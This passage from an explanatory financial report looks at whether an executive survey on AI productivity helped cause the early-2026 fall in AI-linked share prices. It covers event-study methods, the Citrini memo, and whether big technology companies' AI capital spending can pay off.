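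Adding these figures together would count Microsoft more than once, since it appears in every row. Asia Financial's "over $1 trillion by mid-February" could match either the four companies or the five, though only the total for the four is given directly, by Bloomberg, and the total for the five has to be calculated.

These are losses in market value, and no company spent or destroyed the money. On 29 January Microsoft had the same data centres, customers and cash as the day before, but buyers would pay only $433.50 for a share that had cost about $482. Shareholders who sold that day received less, and those who kept their shares had a loss on paper that later trading could reverse or deepen. Amazon's $200 billion, by contrast, was money the company intended to pay to builders and equipment makers. A headline about technology companies "losing a trillion on AI" can easily confuse the two.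 A lower share price still affects a company, which has to give employees more shares for the same pay and raises less money if it issues new ones.

### Two fears at once

Most of the reasons reported that fortnight were either doubt that AI was strong enough to earn back what companies such as Amazon spend on it, or fear that it was strong enough to ruin companies such as Thomson Reuters. Wittenstein and Vlastelica described these reasons as increasingly at odds, and Snyder (2026), in *What Price Is Right?*, called them "two seemingly incompatible stories". Julia Wang, a chief investment officer at Nomura International Wealth Management, told Bloomberg Television that "those two things can't be true at the same time."

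AI could wipe out far more revenue than it earns if most of the benefit goes to customers. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for legal research and an AI tool does the same job for $10. The old supplier loses $100 of revenue, the AI company gains $10 and the law firm saves $90. If this happened across a whole industry, the companies that had paid for the data centres could lose money even though AI had replaced the old suppliers. These prices are invented, but competition between AI developers with similar products would push real prices in the same direction.

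The fears can also apply to different periods. Amazon needs revenue from its new equipment within a few years, because the chips soon become outdated. A software company's value depends heavily on profits a decade or more away. AI could therefore spread too slowly to repay the 2026 spending and still take most of the software company's business by the mid-2030s.

Both fears can apply to the same company. Ed Yardeni, who runs an economic research firm, argued that AI can write AI code, so each new generation of products quickly makes the last one obsolete. In *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout*, Pringle (2026) reported his view that this pace had recently frightened investors. If he was right, a company may build an impressive product and lose its customers to a better one before it has recovered the cost. Microsoft was exposed to both fears because it was spending heavily on data centres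 and selling office software that AI agents might replace. Dogra and Murugaboopathy attributed the fall in its shares partly to competition from Google's Gemini and from Claude Cowork. Ford and Reinicke noted that only 15 million of the hundreds of millions of people who used Microsoft's products paid for Copilot, its AI assistant.

Some investors may also hold one fear and some the other, since a share price reflects the views of everyone who trades. But a single investor can reasonably hold both, as long as they are fears about what might happen. In the invented example below, an investor considers three possible futures for a company that spends heavily on AI and for a software company.

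| Outcome | Value of the AI spender's share | Value of the software share | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | $60 | $100 | 10% | 25% |
| AI helps most companies | $110 | $110 | 80% | 50% |
| AI displaces software | $120 | $30 | 10% | 25% |

At first the investor values the spender's share at $106 (0.1 × 60 + 0.8 × 110 + 0.1 × 120) and the software share at $101. Once the investor thinks both extremes more likely, the values fall to $100 and $87.50, or by about 6% and 13%. Both shares fall even though AI cannot both disappoint and displace software in this example.

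Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank described the actual market in similar terms. In the note that Pringle reported, he wrote that as recently as October, prices had implied that almost every technology company would win from AI, when in his opinion nobody could yet know which ones would. Investors who stopped expecting that middle outcome had reason to sell both kinds of share.

Wang's objection is stronger against anyone who is certain of both fears and applies them to the whole economy. Money that customers save on software raises their profits or lowers prices for others, so a broad index should fall much less than software shares, as it did in February. Kitco's *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026) reported that eight of the S&P 500's eleven sectors had risen while software was falling. Energy, materials, industrial companies and makers of household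 staples had each risen at least 10%.

### Which fear the survey supports

The executive survey supports doubt about returns, since customers who see no gain from AI have less reason to pay more for it. Investors who already wondered how Amazon would recover $200 billion could take the survey as confirmation, but they could not have learned anything from it about Amazon's own customers, who may differ a good deal from the average firm.

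The survey is mildly reassuring about displacement. The argument about charging per user depends on customers cutting staff, and more than 90% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment. Executives expected AI to reduce employment by only 0.7% over the next three years, or 1.2% in the United States. If the number of software users fell in proportion, a supplier would lose about 1% of its revenue over three years. By comparison, Thomson Reuters lost nearly 18% of its market value in one day. People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* reported both results in its headline. An investor could have taken the productivity result as a reason to sell Amazon and the jobs result as a reason to buy Thomson Reuters.

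The survey offers limited reassurance because the researchers did not ask whether firms were replacing existing suppliers with AI. A law firm could replace its legal database with Claude without changing its staff or sales. Its managing partner would truthfully answer "no effect" on both employment and sales per employee, even though the database company had lost a customer. Most of the executives also answered before they could have tried Anthropic's plug-ins.

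The survey could therefore have added to the losses at Amazon or Microsoft, but it was not a reason to sell shares in LegalZoom, CBRE or C.H. Robinson. Fortune did not cover it until 17 February, after all the falls described above.

Gains in Asian chipmakers' shares also show how limited the doubt about returns was. Between 1 January and 13 February, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC gained $293.89 billion in market value and Samsung Electronics gained $272.88 billion, according to Dogra and Murugaboopathy. Their combined gain was half the combined loss of Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Alphabet. When Wall Street fell on 12 February, South Korea's main index, the Kospi, rose 3.1%, helped by Samsung and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix. Most Asian markets fell the next day, but AFP's *Asian stocks track Wall St down as traders rethink tech bets* (2026) reported gains for Samsung, the Japanese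 equipment makers Advantest and Tokyo Electron, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

The gains were not continuous: on 5 February the Kospi had dropped 3.86%, which Edwards (2026), in *The ‘dumb money’ steps in as traders lose $1 trillion*, called the worst fall among the markets open that morning. Over the whole period, though, investors were willing to pay more for shares in companies that made AI hardware. Those companies are paid whether or not their customers earn a return on it. If investors had concluded that AI was useless to businesses, they should have expected orders to dry up and sold their shares in chipmakers as well.

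### Prices from late February to November

Some companies whose shares had fallen on fears that AI would displace them recovered part of their losses within weeks. On 24 February Anthropic announced that Claude Cowork would connect to products from DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce, and a Thomson Reuters executive took part in the event. Thomson Reuters shares rose 11% and RELX shares 5.5%, The Law Gazette reported, as investors began to see Anthropic as a possible partner. Investors were still nervous, however, and a gloomy research memo brought the S&P 500 down again at the end of the month.

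Technology shares later recovered, and the Nasdaq reached a new peak in June. It fell 3.2% in July, its worst July in 20 years, and on the 29th it was 10% below that peak. *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026) linked the fall to concern that earnings were not growing as fast as capital spending. Amazon and Microsoft rose when they reported strong results at about that time, while SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, fell in early August after spending more than analysts had forecast. As with Meta and Microsoft in January, investors' reaction to a company's spending depended on what the spending had produced.

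In the autumn the selling reached the chipmakers. Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026) attributed a drop in AI-linked Asian shares on 14 September to a call for slower development by the heads of the leading AI developers. By the end of the month, The Business Times' *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* (2026) found that fear of a slowdown in AI funding was most visible in chip shares. These shares kept falling in October even as chipmakers posted record profits, according to CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026). In February investors had doubted that the spending would be profitable but had expected it to continue, whereas by the autumn some doubted that it would continue.

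Reuters' *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026) reported that on 5 November an index of chip shares was briefly down by 10% or more and technology shares were heading for their worst fall since June. On 25 November the Kospi fell 4.5% after another drop in American technology shares. The Business Times' *Asian stocks fall as AI trade falters* (2026) put this down to renewed doubts about how long the AI boom in shares could last.

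## Whether the survey could have moved share prices

Unless investors saw the results early, the survey cannot have caused any of the loss of more than $1 trillion that Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported on Sunday 15 February 2026. Their figure covered prices only up to Friday's close. The NBER appears to have issued *Firm Data on AI* on Monday 16 February, when American stock markets were closed for a public holiday.

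### Whether anyone saw it early

The edition that Yotzov and colleagues issued through the Hoover Institution is dated only February 2026, so it may have come out some days before or after the NBER's. The Atlanta Fed's edition followed on 24 March.

No complete version of the paper can have existed much before February. The German panel asked its AI questions in January, and its questionnaires stay open for about three weeks. The British panel's last round ran from 9 to 23 January, according to the Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026). When Microsoft lost $357 billion of market value on 29 January, the authors can barely have had all the survey responses, let alone a complete paper. The Bank published results from the January round on 5 February, but they covered prices, wages and employment, not AI.

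The Atlanta Fed had collected the American answers earlier, in November. Bloom said in a webinar on 19 February that executives answer unpaid because they get to see the data and compare their firms with others, so some may have seen the American figures before the public did. But learning that other firms had also noticed little effect from AI would be an unlikely reason for executives to start selling Amazon shares.

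The earliest known press account is Rogelberg's *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment* (2026), which Fortune published at 1:32 p.m. New York time on Tuesday 17 February, about two and a half hours before the first trading day after the release closed. Other outlets picked up the story from Fortune, and Tom's Hardware credited it in *Over 80% of companies report no productivity gains from AI so far*.

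If an earlier version reached investors, for example in the second week of February, it could have contributed to the fall of 12 February. But traders who talked to reporters that day mentioned Cisco, freight companies and borrowed money, and did not mention a survey.

The S&P 500 rose 1.1% and the Nasdaq 1.5% over the four trading days after 16 February, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/20/2026* (2026). The survey could still have held AI-linked shares back, because they might have risen further without it. Economists have a standard method for estimating how far a share would have moved without a piece of news.

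### How an event study works

An event study starts on the first day investors could trade on the news. For this survey and American shares, that is Tuesday 17 February. European exchanges were open on the Monday, so a study of European shares would start a day earlier. Researchers often add a few more days in case some investors read the news late, but a longer window also includes more unrelated events.

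The researcher then estimates how the share normally moves with the market. This takes daily returns, meaning percentage changes in price, for the share and for a market index over some months before the event. A straight line fitted through these pairs of returns has a slope, b, which measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and an intercept, a, which is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move. On each day of the window the abnormal return is

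AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

where R is the share's actual return and Rm is the market's. Suppose a is zero, b is 1.5, the market rises 1% and the share rises 0.5%. The share should have risen 1.5%, so its abnormal return is −1%. It had a bad day even though its price went up.

The researcher adds the daily abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return, then compares it with the share's ordinary variation, because a share has abnormal returns even on days without news. If abnormal returns on such days have a standard deviation of s and are independent from day to day, their sum over n days has a standard deviation of s × √n. By convention, a cumulative abnormal return is statistically significant if it is at least about twice that standard deviation, since chance alone produces one so large only about one time in 20.

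### Nvidia in the week of the release

Nvidia is a reasonable test case because its sales depend on other companies continuing to buy AI equipment. The index values below are from the Associated Press. Nvidia's prices are from Investing.com's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026), Zacks Equity Research's *Nvidia (NVDA) Outpaces Stock Market Gains* (2026), The Motley Fool's *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Share Price and News* (2026) and Marketlog (2026). The 19 February close is calculated from the next day's reported change. The values of a and b are assumptions, not estimates. The last two columns both use a = 0. One uses b = 1, meaning Nvidia normally moves as much as the S&P 500, and the other uses b = 2, meaning it normally moves twice as much, which is probably more accurate for such a volatile share.

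| Date | S&P 500 | Change | Nvidia | Change | AR if b = 1 | AR if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 6,836.17 | | $182.81 | | | |
| 17 February | 6,843.22 | +0.10% | $184.97 | +1.18% | +1.08% | +0.98% |
| 18 February | 6,881.31 | +0.56% | $187.98 | +1.63% | +1.07% | +0.51% |
| 19 February | 6,861.90 | −0.28% | $187.90 | −0.04% | +0.24% | +0.52% |
| 20 February | 6,909.51 | +0.69% | $189.82 | +1.02% | +0.33% | −0.37% |
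| Four days | | +1.1% | | +3.8% | +2.7% | +1.6% |

Nvidia did better than the market whichever value of b one prefers. If the survey had frightened its shareholders, the sum should be negative.

The gain is too small to mean much, however. V-Lab's *NVIDIA Corp Asy. MEM Volatility Analysis* (2026), a forecast from New York University, put Nvidia's volatility at 39.52% for 20 February. If that is a yearly rate, dividing it by the square root of the roughly 252 trading days in a year gives about 2.5% a day. Part of this is movement shared with the whole market, so the standard deviation of Nvidia's abnormal returns was lower, perhaps 2% a day. Over four days it would be about 4%, which is more than either 1.6% or 2.7%.

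A fall would have been just as hard to detect. Nvidia would have needed an abnormal return of about −4% on a single day to reach twice the ordinary variation. Investing.com gave its market value in mid-February as $4.44 trillion, so the survey could have cost Nvidia's shareholders well over $100 billion on the Tuesday without the loss being distinguishable from ordinary variation. A modest loss of confidence, like the one that took 3% off a share in the earlier example, would usually go undetected too.

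Averaging over several companies makes the test sharper, but less than one might hope. For n companies whose abnormal returns have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r with one another, the average has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

With five companies and an s of 2%, this is 0.9% if their shares move independently but 1.5% if the correlation between them is 0.5. Investors in February were trading AI-linked shares as a group, so the correlation was probably high.

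### The trouble with the benchmark

The S&P 500 weights companies by market value, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are among the largest. If bad news about AI lowers all five share prices, it also lowers the index, and part of the loss appears in the event study as a general fall in the market.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI-linked companies make up a third of the index and a survey lowers their shares by 3% while other shares stay flat. The index falls by 1%. If b is 1, each AI-linked share has an abnormal return of −2%, which misses a third of the survey's effect. If b is 2, the abnormal return is −1%, which misses two-thirds. Using the Nasdaq would understate the effect even more, because the same companies have a greater weight in it.

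A better benchmark would be an index that weights every company equally, or one with few giant technology companies. The Russell 2000, which covers smaller companies, rose by about 0.6% between 13 and 20 February. Nvidia beat it by 3.2 percentage points, so the choice of benchmark does not hide a loss here. The estimates of a and b would also need care. Investors were already selling AI-linked shares heavily in the weeks before the release, so a line fitted to those weeks would describe how a share behaves in a sell-off, which may differ from how it normally behaves.

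### Other news in the same four days

A better benchmark would not remove the effect of other news about AI. On Wednesday 18 February, Nvidia rose after Meta announced a deal to use millions of its chips in data centres, and WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 2/18/2026* (2026) called Nvidia the strongest force lifting the market. Reports on the American economy were also better than expected that day. Palantir gained 1.8%, but the bank Mizuho had just raised its rating of the company, as *Stock Market Today, Feb. 18* (2026) reported.

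The Meta deal alone makes it impossible to isolate the survey's effect on Nvidia's shares using daily prices. Nvidia's abnormal return that day was about 0.5%, assuming b is 2. The deal may have added 0.5% and the survey nothing, or the deal may have added 2% while the survey took away 1.5%.

Tuesday the 17th is the better day to examine, though it was also eventful. The S&P 500 ranged from a gain of 0.5% to a loss of nearly 1% before closing up 0.1%, and Nvidia was at times one of the biggest drags on the market and at times one of its main supports (Associated Press, 2026, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/17/2026*). A Federal Reserve governor also spoke about AI and jobs in New York that day (Barr, 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). Minute-by-minute prices might show whether AI-linked shares dropped just after 1:32 p.m., when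 Fortune's article appeared. But the paper had probably been public since the day before, so professional investors could have read it before the article came out.

On Friday the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's tariffs, and Trump promised new ones by other means. Nvidia was also due to publish its results on 25 February, so some investors were buying or selling in anticipation.

An event study of the survey would also have difficulty predicting the direction of the effect. Robeco (2026) noted in *Divergent* that, by mid-February, investors had moved from worrying that AI was overhyped to fearing that it could automate large parts of the economy. The survey supported the first worry but not the second, so it could have pushed prices either way.

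Comparing two groups of shares would deal with this better than testing Nvidia alone. If investors believed the survey, companies that spend heavily on AI should have done worse than companies that investors expected AI to displace. Subtracting one group's return from the other's would also cancel out much of the effect of the day's general news. Eisfeldt and co-authors, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, used similar logic to study the release of ChatGPT. They estimated that in the two weeks after the release, firms whose workforces were more exposed to AI gained about 5% in value.

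The available evidence suggests that investors were not reassured that week. On 19 February, two days after Fortune's article, the owner of Booking.com was among the larger losers because investors feared that AI competitors would take its customers, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 2/19/2026* (2026). Companies that lend to businesses seen as possible victims of AI also fell sharply. Investors were still selling because they feared displacement, although the survey gave them some reason to doubt it.

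No published event study of the survey has come to light.

### The MIT report of August 2025

On one earlier occasion, a gloomy report on AI did precede a fall in technology shares. In the summer of 2025 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology circulated *The GenAI Divide*, which reported that 95% of organisations had seen no return from generative AI. Fortune covered it on Monday 18 August. The next day Nvidia fell 3.5% and Palantir nearly 10%.

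Other events besides the report could explain the fall. A few days earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI, and Nolan's headline put that warning first. Investors were also waiting for a speech that Friday by Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, which could have changed their expectations of interest rates. Citron Research, a short seller that profits when the shares it bets against fall, had just argued that Palantir was worth a fraction of its price.

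The S&P 500 lost about 0.6% on 19 August. With b at 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −2.3%, which is close to one standard deviation, and a fall of that size often happens without any famous report. Palantir's fall was much more unusual. Palantir sells AI software to businesses, so a study of disappointed customers was worse news for it than for most companies, but Citron's attack explains the fall at least as well.

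The evidence behind the 95% was thin. The MIT group interviewed people at about 50 organisations, questioned some 150 business leaders and reviewed a few hundred public AI projects. The executive survey was far larger and more careful, yet AI-linked shares rose in the week it came out. Novelty may partly explain the difference. Share prices should respond only to news that investors did not already expect, and by February 2026 investors had been hearing for six months that companies could not find their return on AI. In the article that made the survey widely known, Rogelberg also quoted a recent blog post in which Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic data. An investor who followed such commentary would have learned little from the survey's headline result.

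### The Citrini memo

The week after the survey came out, a different document was blamed, with better reason, for a fall in the market. On Sunday 22 February, the small research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. It is a fictional memo of about 7,000 words, dated June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that unemployment reaches about 10% and consumer spending collapses.

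On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.04% to 6,837.75, the Nasdaq 1.13% and the Dow 1.66%, according to a live market report reposted by the blogger juliachencoding in *Feb 23 2026* (2026). *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) noted that many companies named in the memo fell much further. The software makers Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13%. *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026), a trader's commentary written that afternoon, called the memo the primary reason for the selling but noted that its authors had said it was not a prediction.

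This fall, too, had other possible causes. Trump had decided to raise global tariffs after the court ruling, and Anthropic had just outlined new abilities for its coding product, Claude Code. The Anthropic announcement was the usual explanation for IBM's fall. TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming tariffs, although its writer thought fear of AI mattered more. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the memo may have partly caused the dip.

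The timing of Monday's trading doesn't quite fit the idea that the memo caused the fall. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood*, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly turned positive, even though the memo had been public since Sunday. If investors had read and believed it that day, they should have sold when the market opened on Monday. But TheStreet Pro describes the memo circulating on Wall Street throughout Monday, so some investors may have read it only after trading began.

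Nvidia's shares rose 0.9% that day, to $191.55, which suggests that the memo, rather than tariffs, was the main cause. A tariff scare should hurt Nvidia, which sells hardware made largely in Asia, whereas a story about AI becoming alarmingly capable should help it, because it supplies the chips AI runs on. With b at 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was about +3%, larger than on any day of the previous week but less than twice its ordinary variation.

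Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, answered the memo within days, arguing that its authors had ignored the fundamentals of macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The executive survey set off no such dispute on Wall Street. The memo was new, had a known release time, named companies to sell and played on a fear already widespread in the market. The survey named no companies, and its finding on jobs weighed against that fear.

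### How well news explains prices at all

Both episodes raise the question of how often anyone can match a market move to news. Cutler, Poterba and Summers made the best-known attempt in *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1988; journal version 1989). They looked first at economic news. Since investors react only to surprises, they used statistical models to forecast series such as industrial production, inflation and interest rates from their past values, and treated the forecast errors as the news. These surprises could explain about a third of the variance of stock returns at most.

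Cutler and colleagues examined whether the rest came from events that economic statistics miss. They found that the market had responded relatively little to major political and world events. They also looked at the explanations that the *New York Times* had printed for the 50 largest daily moves since the Second World War, and found that on many of those days there was no major news. They concluded that news about future profits and interest rates does not fully account for share prices.

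Cornell (2013), in *What Moves Stock Prices*, re-examined whether news explains large changes in share prices, using examples from later decades, including the 2008 financial crisis. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, Cornell concluded that large moves had become harder to tie to news despite much better information technology. Cornell added that the unexplained moves had grown larger.

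Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, who co-wrote the executive survey, have also studied whether news explains share price moves, and they give it a larger role. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 8,000 large daily moves in 19 national stock markets, going back to 1900 for the United States. For American shares, it counts a rise or fall of at least 2.5% as a jump. People read the next day's newspapers and recorded the cause that journalists gave, the country it came from and how clear the explanation was.

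Baker and colleagues found that over the past century jumps have become more closely tied to readily identifiable developments. News about monetary policy and government spending accounts for an outsized share of upward jumps. They also found that markets were calmer after jumps whose cause was clear to journalists than after other jumps.

The two lines of research can be reconciled because they asked different questions. Cutler and colleagues asked whether the news was important enough to justify the move, while Baker and colleagues asked what people at the time believed had caused it. A newspaper can clearly attribute a move to news that was far too small to justify it, as with the former karaoke company that upset freight shares on 12 February. Baker and colleagues allow for this in slides for a lecture hosted by ABFER (2025), an Asian network of economists, where they expect journalists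 to discuss the perceived drivers of a move even when speculation or irrational behaviour lies behind it.

The S&P 500's falls of 1.6% on 12 February and 1.04% on 23 February are too small to count as jumps under the 2.5% rule. This calls for caution, because smaller moves are more likely to be ordinary variation that is explained after the fact. But Bloom and Davis's method of reading next-day accounts can be applied to moves of any size. Accounts from the fortnight in which the trillion dollars was lost gave Microsoft's spending, Anthropic's plug-ins, Amazon's $200 billion and Cisco's margins as causes. They did not give Bloom and Davis's survey as one.

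## What the findings imply for AI capital spending

The executive survey could have been a sound reason to doubt the big technology companies' spending even if it moved no share prices in February. Whether it was depends on how much the companies are spending and how their customers' productivity affects their revenue.

### The plans in February and in October

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the four largest spenders' plans for 2026 at different points in the year. The table gives the plans in billions of dollars. Microsoft's figure for the start of the year is an estimate.

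| Date of plan | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | 140 or more | about 630–660 |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Most reports in February rounded the total to $650 billion, including Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026). Some totals cover other companies. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) gives at least $650 billion for "big tech" and includes Apple and the Chinese retailer Alibaba among the examples. By mid-February Morgan Stanley was forecasting $740 billion for the hyperscalers, up from $570 billion a couple of months earlier, according to Axios' *Investors are falling out of love with AI*.

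The four companies therefore raised their plans by about $85 billion after the survey came out, using the midpoint of each range. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Microsoft made a small cut in October because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut does not suggest weaker demand. The *Financial Times* put the four companies' capital spending from 2023 to June 2026 at $1.1 trillion, according to the Chinese business site 观点网 (*四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元*, 2026). This spending has used up much of their spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

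### From customers' productivity to suppliers' profits

Pessimists argue that customers see no gain from AI, so they will not pay more for it. If so, AI revenue will fall short of what AI companies need, which means these companies are spending too much and their share prices are too high.

The survey shows that customers had seen little gain from AI by the end of 2025, but in the February webinar Bloom reported that only 39% of American executives expected no effect on productivity over the next three years. Firms may also buy more AI before they see any gain, as many of the finance chiefs in the Duke survey planned to do in 2026.

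A gain can also cover the price of AI and still be too small for an executive to notice. Suppose a subscription costs $30 a month, or $360 a year, and an employee costs the firm $80,000 a year. The subscription pays for itself if the employee gets 0.45% more done. No chief executive could detect that in a year's sales figures, so a firm could truthfully answer "no effect" and still be right to renew. But suppliers would not earn much at that price. If all of the roughly 250 million workers in the four countries had a subscription, the revenue would be $90 billion a year.

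In February, according to Axios, Morgan Stanley's analysts said, "Demand for compute continues to exceed supply by a wide margin." Some of the biggest buyers of compute, or processing power, are AI developers such as OpenAI, which pay for it partly with investors' money. Their orders show that investors expect businesses and consumers to pay for AI eventually, which is weaker evidence of demand for AI than payments from those customers.

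Even where AI raises productivity, the gain may go to a firm's customers as lower prices. If a design agency's staff produced 10% more with AI, but its competitors used the same tools and competition led the agency and its rivals to cut prices by 9%, the agency's revenue per employee would barely change. The executive survey asked about the volume of sales, which should include the extra designs, but an executive who relied on revenue figures would have reported no effect. The agency would still have to pay for AI to match its competitors' prices.

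Suppliers' revenue also depends on things other than the productivity of their business customers. Meta has no cloud business and uses AI to target advertisements, so it can earn a return without selling AI. A firm can also pay for an AI tool by cancelling older software, without any change in its output. But suppliers can do badly even if their customers do very well, because competition between AI developers may leave most of the benefit with the customers.

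The last step in the argument treats overspending and overpriced shares as the same thing. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 without its AI project, and the project will lose $10 a share. The shares are then worth $90, so investors who pay $100 are paying too much, but those who pay $80 get a bargain even though the company is wasting money. After Microsoft's and Amazon's shares fell, an investor could have believed that both companies were overspending and still thought their shares were worth buying.

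### What the companies need to earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue the spending requires. It rests on these assumptions:

- The companies spend $650 billion in 2026, all of it on AI.
- They write off the cost in equal parts over five years.
- Investors require a return of 10% a year on whatever the companies have not yet written off.
- All the equipment starts work at once, and there is no tax.

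The write-off is $130 billion a year, and the return adds $65 billion in the first year:

650 / 5 + 0.10 × 650 = 130 + 65 = $195 billion

The return shrinks as the companies write off the equipment. By the third year it is $39 billion, which brings the total down from $195 billion in the first year to $169 billion. These figures exclude electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs took 40% of revenue, the companies would need $325 billion of revenue in the first year to have $195 billion left.

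The executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. If yearly output is roughly $30 trillion in the United States, $5 trillion in Germany, $4 trillion in Britain and $2 trillion in Australia, or $41 trillion in total, that increase would be worth about $330 billion a year. The average gives Germany too much weight, because so many of the responses were German. Applying each country's own forecast to its own output gives about $400 billion a year.

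Firms would also save on wages, since the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%. If wages make up 60% of output, the saving is about $170 billion a year. Adding the $330 billion of extra output brings the total benefit to roughly $500 billion. The table shows how much AI suppliers would receive if customers paid them different shares of these sums.

| Share paid to AI suppliers | Of the extra output ($330 billion) | Of extra output and saved wages ($500 billion) |
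|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33 billion | $50 billion |
| 25% | $83 billion | $125 billion |
| 40% | $132 billion | $200 billion |
| 60% | $198 billion | $300 billion |

To cover $195 billion in costs, suppliers would need about 60% of the value of the extra output, or about 40% of the wider benefit. Those are large shares for suppliers with competitors. The executives also forecast the total effect after three years. If it built up evenly, the extra output would be worth only about $110 billion in the first year, so suppliers could not cover their costs that year even if customers paid them all of it.

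Different assumptions can make the yearly write-off much lower. According to Fitzgerald, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which the company generally writes off over six years. The rest went on data centres, which it writes off over seven to 40 years. If all four companies divided their spending in this way, and the buildings lasted 20 years on average, the yearly write-off would be $82 billion instead of $130 billion. But an asset's accounting life is the company's own estimate, and if better chips made the equipment worthless after three years, the write-off would be $217 billion. Not all of the spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud unit accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, and Amazon also builds warehouses.

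Suppliers also earn revenue from consumers, governments, advertisers and firms in the rest of the world. With that revenue included, the executives' modest forecast is compatible with a reasonable return on one year of spending.

The executives' forecast is much harder to reconcile with several years of such spending. If the companies spent $650 billion every year, then by the fifth year they would be writing off $650 billion a year and would owe investors a return of $195 billion on top. The total of $845 billion a year, before running costs, is far more than the whole $500 billion benefit the executives expected. The forecast ended in 2028, and firms may gain more after that. But investors who expected spending to continue at this level and pay off had to believe either that executives were underestimating AI or that most of the revenue would come from elsewhere.

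### What people made of the survey

The phrase "big bet" on AI productivity, and the argument about it, probably come from the economist Markus Brunnermeier, host of the Princeton webinar series Markus' Academy, rather than from Bloom. The phrase appears in slides for the 19 February webinar that have Bloom's name on the first page. However, the event page credits the introductions to Brunnermeier (Markus' Academy, 2026), and the published summary of Bloom's talk begins more than eight minutes in and does not mention a bet.

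The slides list the US government among those betting on AI because its debt is sustainable only if productivity jumps. One slide also shows a circle of payments in which Nvidia invests $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends $100 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's profits and OpenAI's valuation both rise without any payment from an outside customer.

Bloom's part of the webinar was more hopeful. Bloom compared the survey with a very wide range of forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to bring economic growth of 10–20% a year, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expected a total of about 0.5% over a decade. Bloom suggested that managers' expectations may be the best data available because there is so little precedent. According to the summary, executives expect AI to double productivity growth. This slightly overstates the American forecast, which would add about 0.74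 percentage points a year to growth of around 1%.

Bloom also said that the expected gains, if they lasted, might justify lower interest rates, because an economy that can produce more has less inflation. Lower rates usually raise share prices, so investors who agreed with him would have had a reason to buy. The summary does not include Bloom's view on whether the $650 billion in spending would pay for itself.

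Wells linked the survey to the spending more directly in the Richmond Fed article, writing that the results support economists who expect only muted gains from AI. Wells also reported the counterargument that firms are still learning to use AI, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls the productivity J-curve. Wells warned that if the investments failed, losses could spread to pension funds, insurers and companies outside technology.

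The risk is greater because some of the money is borrowed, and lenders, unlike shareholders, must be paid on schedule even if AI is not yet profitable. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025, according to Wells, and Meta financed $26 billion of a $29 billion data centre expansion with debt.

A more pessimistic commentary first appeared on the Czech economist Lukáš Kovanda's website in late February, and Statement republished it as *Survey finds AI revolution has yet to arrive in companies*. It discussed the survey alongside the large companies' plans to borrow heavily for AI, and concluded that shares in Nvidia and the other leaders were unlikely to rise much without a real breakthrough in AI's abilities. The commentary reports both the poor results of the past three years and the executives' forecasts, but it doesn't explain why the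 results should matter more.

No fund manager or bank analyst is known to have cited the paper as a reason to buy or sell. Torsten Slok, whom Rogelberg quoted, was discussing official economic data rather than the survey.

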